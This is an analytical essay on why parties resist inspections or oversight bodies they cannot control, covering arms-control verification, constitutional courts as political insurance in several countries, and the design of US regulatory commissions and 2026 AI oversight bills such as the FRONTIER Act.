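A government may refuse inspectors because of what they would see, no matter who sends them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but they may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit.

In their model, country A monitors country B, which might arm in secret. B will keep the deal if

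δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given year, τ is the chance of detecting one that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is what the programme costs. G is B's gain from arming successfully, and S is the surplus the deal creates, which A can use to reward B. As before, δ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. The left-hand side is what B risks losing if it cheats, and the right-hand side is what it expects to gain.

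With Powell's numbers, the total at stake is worth 10, and a conflict would give A 6 and B 3, so the surplus is 1. If B armed successfully, it could secure 9, a gain of 6. If δ is 0.9 and a secret programme costs 0.1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success, A needs at least a 43 per cent chance of detecting the programme each year.

If inspections reveal nothing else, B can safely allow as many as A needs. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. But if inspections also help A in a conflict, at B's expense, and that help is worth more than about 0.5 with these numbers, no division of the benefits will satisfy both sides. Under any division, either A does better by exploiting what it has learned, or B does better by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The table assumes that A has no other source of information and that B's exposure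 grows in proportion to the chance of detection.

| Help that perfect inspections would give A in a conflict | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 per cent | 100 per cent | A deal is possible |
| 0.5 | 46 per cent | 100 per cent | A deal is possible |
| 2 | 56 per cent | 26 per cent | No deal |

Past cases suggest that states resist inspections that could also expose their weaknesses. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty privately warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's officials mostly obstructed visits to his palaces and to the security office that both concealed weapons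 programmes and guarded his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but would not accept the inspections that could have proved it.

These cases are persuasive partly because they rest on private records, including Cabinet papers and tapes of Saddam's meetings. A government that only wanted control of the inspectors would have good reason to complain about espionage in public, but much less reason to do so in private. The American retreat on chemical weapons is similar evidence, because the United States became less keen on inspections when the Soviet Union accepted them, more because of what inspectors would see than because of who would send them.

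Other historians put more weight on rivalry. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as the three main aims of arms control, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so seeking superiority alone shouldn't prevent a deal. This is a good answer when the parties can compensate each other, but it barely addresses a deal that would itself erode one side's superiority.

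Their theory also leaves out most of the control rights. In the model, B only decides whether to open up, and nobody votes, appoints a director or interprets the data. They suggest that a neutral third party could remove the problem by reporting only whether a country has complied. But both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies, and the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to keep out spies. A country afraid of exposure may therefore want a say in choosing the inspectors even if it isn't seeking an advantage.

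Exposure seems to better explain why states reject inspections altogether or put certain sites off limits. The Iran deal, for instance, had close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine monitoring of military bases. Control-seeking better explains the disputes over voting thresholds and the test ban's data centre, both of which negotiators eventually settled. The main exception is the Baruch Plan, where the dispute over the veto was never settled.

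Disputes about what inspections might expose can also have technical solutions. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, because inspectors might learn about other weapons made in the same factories. American negotiators later proposed limiting factory access to one production site, where a sensor could recognise a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987, though neither had become more willing to let the other run the inspections.

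## What do constitutional negotiations show about parties that expect to lose power?

Parties that write a constitution have to share one government afterwards, unlike governments that fail to agree on arms control, which go back to running their own countries. An election may decide within months which party will run the shared government. A party that expects to lose can ask for an independent court with the power to strike down what the winners do. Researchers have called this political insurance, and much of their work has studied whether parties create such courts and whether the courts protect them after they lose.

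### The price of a court

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, argues that politicians create strong courts mainly as political insurance. A party writing a constitution should want such a court if

p × L > C

where p is its chance of losing the first election held under the constitution, L is what losing would cost it, and C is the cost of having judges who may act against its wishes. Suppose losing would cost the party 10 and the court would cost it 3. The party wants the court if its chance of losing is above 30 per cent. If it expects the judges to be loyal, C might fall to 1, and a 10 per cent chance of losing would be enough.

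Ginsburg contrasts this insurance theory with a "pre-commitment" theory, in which parties create courts so that others will trust them to keep the bargain. When one party looks certain to win, the pre-commitment theory implies that the smaller parties should insist on a strong court, while the insurance theory implies that the dominant party should want a weak one, since it will seldom need protection. Ginsburg expects the dominant party to get its way. This is likely if that party can write the constitution alone, but less likely if it needs the smaller parties' consent.

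A court is useful to a party that has lost power only if that party can bring cases to it. Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of his popularity, designed France's Constitutional Council in 1958 so that only a few officeholders could ask it to review a law, and only before the law took effect. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party led a coalition, extended this right to minority groups in parliament. Ginsburg thinks he wanted to guarantee his party access once it was out of power.

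How judges are appointed matters just as much. If one officeholder picks every judge, the court offers the other side no insurance. If two institutions must agree on each judge, they will tend to choose moderates, but they may also fail to choose anyone. If several institutions each fill their own share of the seats, the seats get filled, but perhaps with loyalists. Germany requires two-thirds majorities for its constitutional judges, and its main parties came to share the seats by custom. According to Ginsburg, this custom is stable because Germany's party system is stable.

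### Eighteen new courts

Ginsburg tested his theory on eighteen post-communist countries, nearly all of which created a constitutional court after 1989. He measured a party's dominance by the gap between the seat shares of the two largest parties or blocs, usually at the first election after the constitution. He compared this gap with the number of judges on the court, the length of their terms, and whether citizens could petition the court or ordinary courts could refer cases to it.

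| Feature of the court | Ginsburg's coefficient | What a lead 10 points larger predicts | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | −0.10 per point | One judge fewer | 95 per cent |
| Length of term | −3.05 per 100 points | About four months less | 75 per cent |
| Access | −0.71 per 100 points | 7 points less likely to be open | 70 per cent |
| Index of all three | −6.49 per 100 points | A fall of 0.65 in the index | 97 per cent |

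All four coefficients have the sign that insurance theory predicts, which is the opposite of the sign Ginsburg expects from pre-commitment. But only the coefficients for court size and the index are statistically significant, and court size is the feature least clearly linked to independence. Ginsburg assumes that more judges will make more accurate decisions, though he mentions research suggesting that they may leave the work to one another. A government can also enlarge a court to fill it with supporters.

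The results are fragile too. The size of the lead explains only about a quarter of the variation in the number of judges, and that result would no longer be significant at the 95 per cent level if the Czech Republic alone were left out. Ginsburg also had to assume a length of service for judges appointed for life, and he chose eleven years, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. If he had chosen twenty, the coefficient for term length would have shrunk from −3.05 to about −0.8. The regressions also don't control for other explanations, such as a country's size or which foreign constitution its drafters copied.

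The leading party's seat advantage may not reflect what the drafters expected, because Ginsburg measured it using later elections, whose results they could not have known. He did so because the old communist legislatures showed little about each party's real support. He also contrasts Hungary, where the communists were discredited and the new court was open to everyone, with Bulgaria, where the communists stayed strong and citizens had no access to the court. But the leading party's advantage was 18 points in Hungary and 17 in Bulgaria, so it cannot explain the difference in access.

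Belarus shows that a court's design may be a poor guide to its later independence. It had the smallest gap in the sample, 3 points, and gave its judges eleven-year terms. President Lukashenko defied the court's rulings, and after a disputed referendum in 1996 he gained the power to appoint half its members. Insurance is a reasonable explanation of how some courts began, but eighteen cases and one explanatory variable cannot show that the courts went on to protect parties that lost power.

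### When close elections make courts less independent

A politician who may soon lose office could also use the courts to keep it. Popova (2012), in *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies*, argues that this happens in countries that are neither established democracies nor firm dictatorships. A favourable ruling can keep a rival off the ballot or punish a hostile newspaper. The closer the election, the more useful such rulings are, and the more cases the government cares about. Politicians who doubt they will have long careers have little reason to protect a court that might help them later in opposition.

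Popova studied 800 defamation suits against the media and 252 disputes over candidates' registration in Russia and Ukraine. The chapter *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts* covers the registration disputes from Ukraine's 2002 parliamentary election and Russia's in 2003. The two countries had similar election laws, but Ukraine's election was much more competitive. Pro-government candidates in both countries often broke the rules by using public buildings, staff and money in their campaigns, so impartial courts should have ruled against them more often than against other candidates. Neither country's courts did, and the bias in favour of pro-government candidates was larger in Ukraine.

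This comparison measures what judges did, which Ginsburg's data do not. But it covers only two countries, and they differed in other ways. *Politicians’ Capacity to Pressure the Courts*, another chapter of the book, acknowledges that theories of institutional design predict the same result, because Russia's judges had better formal protection. Less bias in Russia also doesn't mean its courts would have stood up to President Putin in a case he cared about. A government sure of winning may have less reason to interfere in local disputes.

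Popova later tested the argument across many countries in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies*. She found that competition hinders independent courts in new democracies, but that the relationship gradually reverses as democracies mature. This would explain why Ginsburg and Popova can both be right about the same region. A party may favour a strong court while writing the constitution, with several future elections in mind, and then pressure the judges when it is about to lose the next one.

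Researchers disagree about whether electoral competition makes courts more independent in less democratic countries. Epperly, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, expects competition to matter more there, because losing office is more dangerous and independent courts are therefore more valuable as insurance. But the same danger gives rulers a stronger motive to use the courts to stay in office. *Electoral Uncertainty and Judicial Dependence* attributes the crisis in Ukraine's courts to the high stakes of its elections and the low risk of punishment for officials who put pressure on judges. Wang (2020), in *The More Authoritarian, the More Judicial Independence*, gives a different reason why competition may weaken courts. Some authoritarian governments want independent courts, but competition weakens their control over local officials, which makes these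 governments less able to protect judges from interference.

*Political Competition and Judicial Independence* (Boston, Carlson and colleagues, 2023), a larger recent study, compares three kinds of competition across 936 country-years from 44 democracies that had lasted at least five years. Its measure of courts' independence in practice ends in 2010. Courts were more independent where more parties divided the legislature and where elections were more contested. To test insurance theory, the study also looked at swings in seats, and found that courts were no more independent where elections produced large ones.

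Boston and colleagues explain the first two results without insurance theory. A divided legislature struggles to pass laws, so activists take their demands to court, and it also struggles to punish judges whose rulings it dislikes. Independent courts can therefore emerge without any party planning them. The researchers do not count the third result against insurance theory, because it rests on only 55 observations from 14 European countries and a large swing may surprise the politicians who needed insurance. Ginsburg's results also need caution, because a legislature with no dominant party often cannot control a court.

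### South Africa: principles before power

South Africa's National Party, which had ruled under apartheid since 1948, knew that it would lose the first election in which everyone could vote. It began negotiating with the African National Congress (ANC) and other parties while it still controlled the army, the police and the civil service. The parties had little doubt about which way power would shift, so they were not behind a veil of uncertainty.

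South Africa's constitutional talks nearly ended because both sides sought control. They broke down in May 1992, largely over what share of the votes an elected assembly would need to adopt the final constitution. The ANC would accept 70 per cent for most of the text, while the government wanted 75 per cent for a wider range of subjects, including the powers of the regions. Each side chose its threshold with the share of seats it expected to win in mind.

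The parties solved the problem in 1993 by agreeing on part of the final constitution's content before the election. They wrote an interim constitution with 34 principles, which required the final text to include a bill of rights, independent judges and powers for the provinces. A new Constitutional Court would check that the final text complied. With these guarantees, the National Party accepted a two-thirds threshold for adopting the final text, lower than the ANC had offered the year before.

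The National Party also got protection for the transition. Until 1999, any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the new National Assembly could join the cabinet, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president. Joe Slovo, a leading communist allied with the ANC, had proposed in 1992 that the ANC offer temporary power-sharing under a "sunset clause". The National Party had wanted something more permanent, but the temporary arrangement gave its supporters time to adjust without subjecting the ANC to a lasting veto.

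The parties also disagreed about who would choose the judges. A late draft let the president and cabinet appoint most of the Constitutional Court. The small Democratic Party objected, and the negotiators agreed that the president would choose six of the eleven judges from a list drawn up by a judicial commission. The Democratic Party could not expect to control the appointments, so it was probably more interested in keeping the court independent than in winning seats on it.

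The ANC won 252 seats in April 1994 and the National Party won 82, a gap of more than 42 percentage points. Under Ginsburg's theory, a party that dominant should have wanted a weak court. South Africa got one of the strongest courts in the world, which fits pre-commitment better. The National Party needed a guarantee because it knew the ANC would win, and it could demand one because the ANC wanted a peaceful handover.

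In September 1996 the court refused to approve the assembly's first text, partly because it gave the provinces too little power and didn't protect the bill of rights well enough against amendment. The assembly revised the text within about a month, and the court approved it in December. The earlier bargain therefore still limited the majority more than two years after the election.

Insurance was only one cause of this success. Political violence had killed thousands of people since 1990, and both sides feared a civil war that neither could win without heavy losses. Many ANC leaders wanted a bill of rights for its own sake and distrusted the judges whom apartheid governments had appointed, so a new court appealed to them too. It is hard to say how much the ANC gave up by accepting the court.

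### Tunisia: a court without judges

Tunisia's constitution of January 2014 also looks like insurance against losing power. The Islamist party Ennahda had won 41 per cent of the seats in the assembly that wrote it, well short of the two-thirds needed to adopt a constitution. During 2013 gunmen murdered two left-wing politicians, opposition members walked out, and the army overthrew an Islamist president in Egypt. Ennahda had good reason to fear losing power, but its secular opponents also had good reason to fear that it would win again. The assembly approved the constitution with 200 votes out of 216.

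Tunisia's constitution created a Constitutional Court with twelve members, four each chosen by parliament, the president and a judicial council. Ginsburg expects such a division to get the seats filled, because no institution needs another's approval. But each of parliament's four candidates needed votes from two-thirds of its members, or 145 votes, and a 2015 law required parliament to choose first. A deadlock in parliament could therefore delay the whole court.

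When Ennahda lost Tunisia's October 2014 election to Nidaa Tounes, a new secular party, the constitutional court became valuable to it as insurance. The constitution required the court to open within a year of that election, but by 2021 parliament had elected only one of the four judges it was responsible for choosing.

Part of the motive was clearly to control the court, because nearly everyone had accepted its powers and the parties were now arguing over who would use them. Secular and Islamist members opposed each other's candidates, partly because they disagreed about the role of religion in law. Some of this opposition probably came from fear of abuse, since a hostile majority of judges serving nine-year terms could have done lasting harm to either side.

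Weak parties made the problem worse in Tunisia. Nidaa Tounes split soon after its victory, and members voted in secret, so party leaders could not be sure that their own members would keep a deal. Nobody knew which parties would exist at the next vote, whereas Germany's parties, which share constitutional judgeships under a similar threshold, can expect to face each other again and return favours. A temporary body could also review bills, so Tunisian lawmakers could keep legislating without a permanent court.

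By the time Tunisia's parliament tried in 2021 to lower the threshold for electing constitutional court judges to three-fifths, President Kais Saied had his own reasons to prefer an empty court. He refused to sign the amendment, arguing that the deadline for creating the court had passed years earlier. In July he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Under the constitution, lawmakers could have asked the court after thirty days whether his emergency powers should continue, but the court still had no judges. Saied replaced the constitution the following year.

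The court might not have stopped a popular president who had the army's support. But the parties had left themselves no legal way to challenge him because each feared the judges the others might choose. They could have prevented this by agreeing on the first twelve judges in 2014, or by letting the judicial council fill any seat that parliament left empty for six months.

### Chile: two drafts without the other side

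In October 2020, after a year of mass protests, 78 per cent of Chilean voters supported replacing the constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship had introduced in 1980. Right-wing parties won 37 of the 155 seats in the convention elected to write the new one. A draft needed two-thirds of the votes, so the right was 15 seats short of a veto. Left-wing members and independents wrote a text that would have abolished the Senate and recognised Indigenous nations within a "plurinational" state. In September 2022 about 62 per cent of voters rejected it.

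The parties in Congress designed the second attempt more cautiously. They agreed on twelve basic principles, appointed experts to write a first draft, and set up a panel of lawyers to check the text against the principles. But in May 2023 the right won 34 of the 51 seats on the elected council that would revise the draft, more than the 31 votes needed to change it. The council's largest party, the Republicans, had opposed writing a new constitution at all. The council made the experts' compromise much more conservative, and about 56 per cent of voters rejected it in December.

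South Africa's constitutional negotiations and Chile's second attempt at a new constitution both had agreed principles and a body to check the text against them. South Africa's majority party also had slightly too few seats to adopt a constitution alone.

| Draft | Votes needed in the assembly | Seats outside the leading side | Could the others block it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 2014 | Two-thirds | 59 per cent (all except Ennahda) | Yes | In force until 2021–22, but without its court |
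| South Africa, 1996 | Two-thirds | 36 per cent (all except the ANC) | Yes | In force, with its court |
| Chile, 2022 | Two-thirds | 24 per cent (the right) | No | Rejected by voters |
| Chile, 2023 | Three-fifths | 31 per cent (the left) | No | Rejected by voters |

Four drafts are too few to prove that giving the weaker side a veto produces a lasting constitution, and only Chile held a referendum. The pattern does suggest that a high threshold is a poor substitute for checking who holds the votes. Chile's politicians chose thresholds that would normally force a compromise, but two unusually lopsided elections made them useless, leaving voters as the only remaining check.

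Control-seeking explains less of Chile's failure than it might seem to. Both majorities mainly wrote their preferred policies into their drafts, and much of the public disagreement was over those policies. In 2022 many voters disliked the proposed plurinational state or worried about their property, and some distrusted the convention after a series of scandals. Voting had also become compulsory, which brought out millions of people who had not voted in 2020. In 2023 people were tired of the process, and opponents warned that the new text could restrict abortion.

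Chile's existing constitution also reduced the pressure to compromise, because it would stay in force if voters rejected a draft. The right could accept that outcome in 2022. By 2023 much of the left could too, because it preferred the old constitution, which Congress had amended many times, to a new one written by the Republican Party. In August 2022 Congress had also made the old constitution easier to amend by lowering the threshold to four-sevenths. South Africa's parties had no such alternative, because nearly everybody accepted that the apartheid constitution had to be replaced.

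### Why would the winner keep the bargain?

A court has no army, so a party that wins power could ignore it. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, points out that naming a court as the enforcer of a constitution leaves unexplained why powerful people obey judges. James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, hoped to solve this problem with institutions that gave power to people whose own interests would lead them to defend the rules. Levinson notes that this works only if the institutions are stable, and that Madison never explained why opponents would find them harder to overturn than a list of rights.

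A party in power may support an independent court because it expects to need the court later, when it is out of power. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argues that rival parties can use an independent court to enforce restraint on each other. He says they will keep supporting it only if elections are competitive enough, the court's rulings are moderate enough, and the parties fear losses and care about the future. A preliminary test supported his main hypotheses.

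An example shows why competition between parties and moderation by the court both matter. Suppose that without a court, governing is worth 1 a year to a party and opposition is worth 0. A court reduces the value of governing to 0.8 but raises the value of opposition to 0.4. A government that defies the court gains 0.2 this year but permanently destroys the court's authority. If each year is worth 90 per cent of the one before, the government does better to obey if it expects to hold power in at most about 63 per cent of future years. Suppose instead that the court blocks so much that governing is worth only 0.5, while opposition is still worth 0.4. Two evenly matched parties would then average 0.45 a year with the court and 0.5 without it, so neither would defend it.

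South Africa is a difficult case for this theory. The ANC could expect to govern for a long time, and it kept its majority until 2024. Yet President Mandela publicly accepted a 1995 ruling that struck down two of his proclamations on local government. A province run by the National Party had brought the case. Mandela had formally appointed all eleven of the court's judges, and the court gave Parliament a month to correct the law, so the government gave up fairly little by obeying. The new government also needed the confidence of investors and white officials, and it would have lost some of their confidence by breaking a bargain only two years old.

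*The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) extends the idea of insurance from courts to whole constitutions. A government can turn a court against the people the court was supposed to protect, as happened in Bolivia. According to Verdugo (2019), Bolivia's 2009 constitution contained insurance for likely losers, but President Evo Morales's government removed it with the Constitutional Court's help. Voters elected the judges from a list approved by the legislature, where Morales's party had enough seats to decide who was on it. In 2017 the court set aside the constitution's limit on re-election, which let Morales run for a fourth term.

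Mexico's insurance lasted longer. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed for seven decades when President Ernesto Zedillo gave the Supreme Court more independence and wider powers in 1994. Finkel (2005) explains the reform as a hedge by a party that had begun to lose local elections and was no longer sure of holding national power. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000. Its successors, none of whom could amend the constitution without their rivals' help, left most of the reform in place for more than two decades. In 2024 the governing party, Morena, and its allies won almost enough seats to amend the constitution alone. They secured the one additional Senate vote they needed and made every federal judge stand for election. Voters chose all nine members of a smaller Supreme Court the following June.

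## Do American parties block oversight bodies that they may not control?

American parties have often created agencies that their opponents would one day run, so the prospect of losing control does not always prevent agreement, but it does affect how they design the agency. Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), a study of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, found that Congress was more likely to shield a new agency from the president when the two disagreed about policy, as they usually do under divided government. Congress could place the agency outside the cabinet departments, give it a board instead of a single head, fix its members' terms or require members from both parties. This fits Moe and de Figueiredo's argument that politicians insulate agencies from officeholders they distrust.

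Who creates the agency also matters. In *Agencies by Presidential Design*, Howell and Lewis (2002) compared 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Agencies the executive branch set up by itself were significantly less insulated from the president than those Congress created by law.

Both studies cover only agencies that were created. If a party blocks an agency because the party may not control it, that agency never enters the data. The studies therefore show what kind of compromise the parties reach, but not how often they fail to reach one.

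### Commissions that need both parties

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law against both parties, which share control of it. It has six members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so neither party can open one alone.

Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in 2017 that the FEC had deadlocked on 2.9 per cent of its substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and on 30 per cent in 2016. Ravel had criticized her Republican colleagues, and her figures depend on which votes count as substantive. The voting rule was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the increase. Republican commissioners generally read the law more narrowly than Democrats did, and many of the deadlocks probably came from that disagreement rather than a wish to protect their own side.

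The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats. One seat was already vacant, so only one Republican remained and the board could no longer act formally. In May a district judge ruled that removing two of the Democrats was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

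Trump also removed Democrats from the FEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The effects depended on each body's rules.

| Body | Members needed to act | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FEC | Four of six, with at most three from one party | It lost its quorum by May, after one removal and two departures. |
| Privacy board | Three of five, with at most three from one party | It lost its quorum in January. |
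| FTC | A majority of the members in office | The remaining Republicans carried on without any Democrats. |

The law can limit one party's seats on a commission without requiring the president to fill the rest. A president who removes his opponents from the FTC can leave their seats empty and let his own party run the commission. If he did the same at the FEC, he could only shut it down, because it needs four votes to act and his party cannot supply them. A party that mainly fears abuse of an AI oversight body should prefer the FEC's rule, while one that mainly fears unchecked AI should prefer the FTC's, since a body run by its opponents might still stop a dangerous model.

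### How much protection from removal is left?

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let presidents remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. That September the Court let her removal stand while it considered, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, whether to overrule the 1935 decision and whether courts may prevent a president from removing an official at all. When the Court heard the case in December 2025, most justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

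How far Congress can still protect the members of a new AI agency from removal depends on the Court's judgment in that case. Anyone designing such an agency would be wise to assume that a president can remove its members at will. The Court's interim orders in 2025 had already let Trump do so at several agencies, including the National Labor Relations Board, although the Court indicated that the Federal Reserve might be different because of its unusual structure and history.

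Some kinds of insulation don't rely on removal rules. The Senate can refuse to confirm replacements, a law can require votes from both parties, and courts can enforce duties and deadlines that Congress writes into law. Congress can also let state governments enforce the law, which puts part of the power beyond the president's reach. But most of these measures do much more to stop a president from misusing an agency than to make him use it, so they protect a party that wants strict checks on AI developers less well than one that wants to prevent harassment.

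### Why voters may want some insulation

Stephenson (2008) argues in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that a majority of voters should want agencies to be moderately insulated from presidential control, even if officials have no special expertise. Presidents tend to be more conservative or more liberal than the typical voter, so policy that follows each president closely swings from one side to the other, even if it is about right on average. The argument responds to critics of independent agencies, who hold that elected presidents represent the majority better than officials do.

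In his model, policy is a point on a line. The president wants policy at p, while the agency starts at b. Moving the agency costs the president time and political capital, and the cost rises with the distance and with the level of insulation, β. The policy that results is

(1 − β)p + βb

With β at 0 the president gets exactly what he wants, and with β at 1 he cannot move the agency at all. Stephenson measures the voter's loss as the square of the distance between policy and what the voter wants. It follows from his assumptions that the average loss is

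(1 − β)²σ² + β²(b² + ρ²)

σ is the typical distance between the president and the voter, b is the agency's initial distance from the voter, and ρ is how far the voter's views typically shift after Congress designs the agency. The loss is smallest when β = σ²/(σ² + b² + ρ²).

If all three distances are 2, the best level of insulation is one-third.

| Level of insulation | Voter's average loss |
|---|---|
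| None | 4.0 |
| One-third | 2.7 |
| Two-thirds | 4.0 |
| Complete | 8.0 |

The voter wants more insulation when presidents are more extreme. She wants less if the agency is badly biased or if good policy may need to change suddenly, which is a serious concern for AI. If ρ were 4 instead of 2, the best level of insulation would fall from one-third to one-sixth.

Stephenson's argument is about voters, but a similar calculation shows when parties would agree with them. Suppose the two parties want policies 2 points to either side of a neutral agency's. A party that expects to hold the presidency half the time should want complete insulation. A party that expects to hold it 75 per cent of the time should want half as much, and at 90 per cent only one-fifth as much. A party that thinks only about the current president's term knows who will be in charge, so it should want no insulation if the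 president is its own.

### Who can pass a law before 2029?

Democrats have won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority prevent a vote (National Law Review). The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat agrees.

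| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

A new oversight body will therefore need support from both parties, and Trump's appointees would be the first to run it. If the parties cared only about control, Democrats would try to keep strong powers away from the executive branch until 2029, while Republicans would want those powers to be easy for Trump to use and hard for a successor to turn against them.

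### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bipartisan proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six original sponsors, three from each party, and the bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

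The bill applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger companies have additional duties (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. |
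| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | An outside auditor checks each year whether it follows its own safety plan. |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | A licensed verifier judges whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. |

An auditor could pass a company that faithfully follows a weak plan, so the additional check on the largest developers matters. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

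The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding of risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

These limits protect developers from a Secretary who acts too readily, but the bill does much less to guard against one who refuses to act. A verifier can refer a case but cannot order anything, and the bill bars any other federal official from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In effect this is a green-light rule in which only the Secretary votes, and the president appoints and can dismiss the Secretary.

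The Secretary would also choose the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the system day to day. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), doesn't require the Senate to approve this appointment. The Under Secretary would write the rules for safety plans and decide which verifiers get a licence. Expert panels could advise on licences, and verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. But verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a standard so broad that people with different views of AI could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

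One clause would make the system easier to shrink than to expand. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the bill gives no power to lower them, so covering more companies that way would require Congress to change the law. The thresholds must cover the developers whose work poses catastrophic risks, but an Under Secretary who disliked the law could still argue for exempting some companies.

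The states would give some protection to the party that doesn't hold the presidency. State attorneys general could choose to receive the audit reports, and those who did could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Democrats are set to hold 29 of these offices and Republicans 22, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). A Democratic attorney general could sue a developer that Trump's administration had left alone, and a Republican one could do the same under a Democratic president. But the states could not issue emergency orders.

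In exchange, states would lose the power to impose new safety reporting, audit and verification duties on frontier developers. The sponsors aimed this part of the bill at state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that, after the election, Trahan was rewriting the compromise bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

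This resembles a commitment problem, because a side that had grown stronger asked for more. But the two sponsors had not yet passed anything, so Trahan broke no settled agreement. The reported changes concern what the law would require, and none would stop Trump's Commerce Secretary from appointing the Under Secretary. Trahan would probably have tried to change that if the main aim had been control of the new system.

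### A Senate deal that stalled

Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated over a separate bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that they might introduce it within a week.

The negotiators wanted to legally require developers to design their models to avoid catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, they also wanted to let the government block unsafe releases, though a block could be challenged in federal court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* adds that the bill would have let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of a developer's precautions and send in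 government auditors.

The next day, however, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying he was frustrated and that the committee could not consider a bill until after the election.

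Democrats had a reason to wait, because they were likely to have more influence in January. In August, IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* described them as mostly shut out of digital policy and preparing for a possible return to power. If they waited for that reason, the dispute was about who writes the law rather than who runs the body it creates. The timing fits this explanation, but Klobuchar kept negotiating and Cantwell had objected earlier, so it would be wrong to assume that Democrats were simply stalling.

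### Independent agencies and new committees

Some Democrats and their allies want to create a new agency instead of giving the Commerce Department more power. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency and similar bans.

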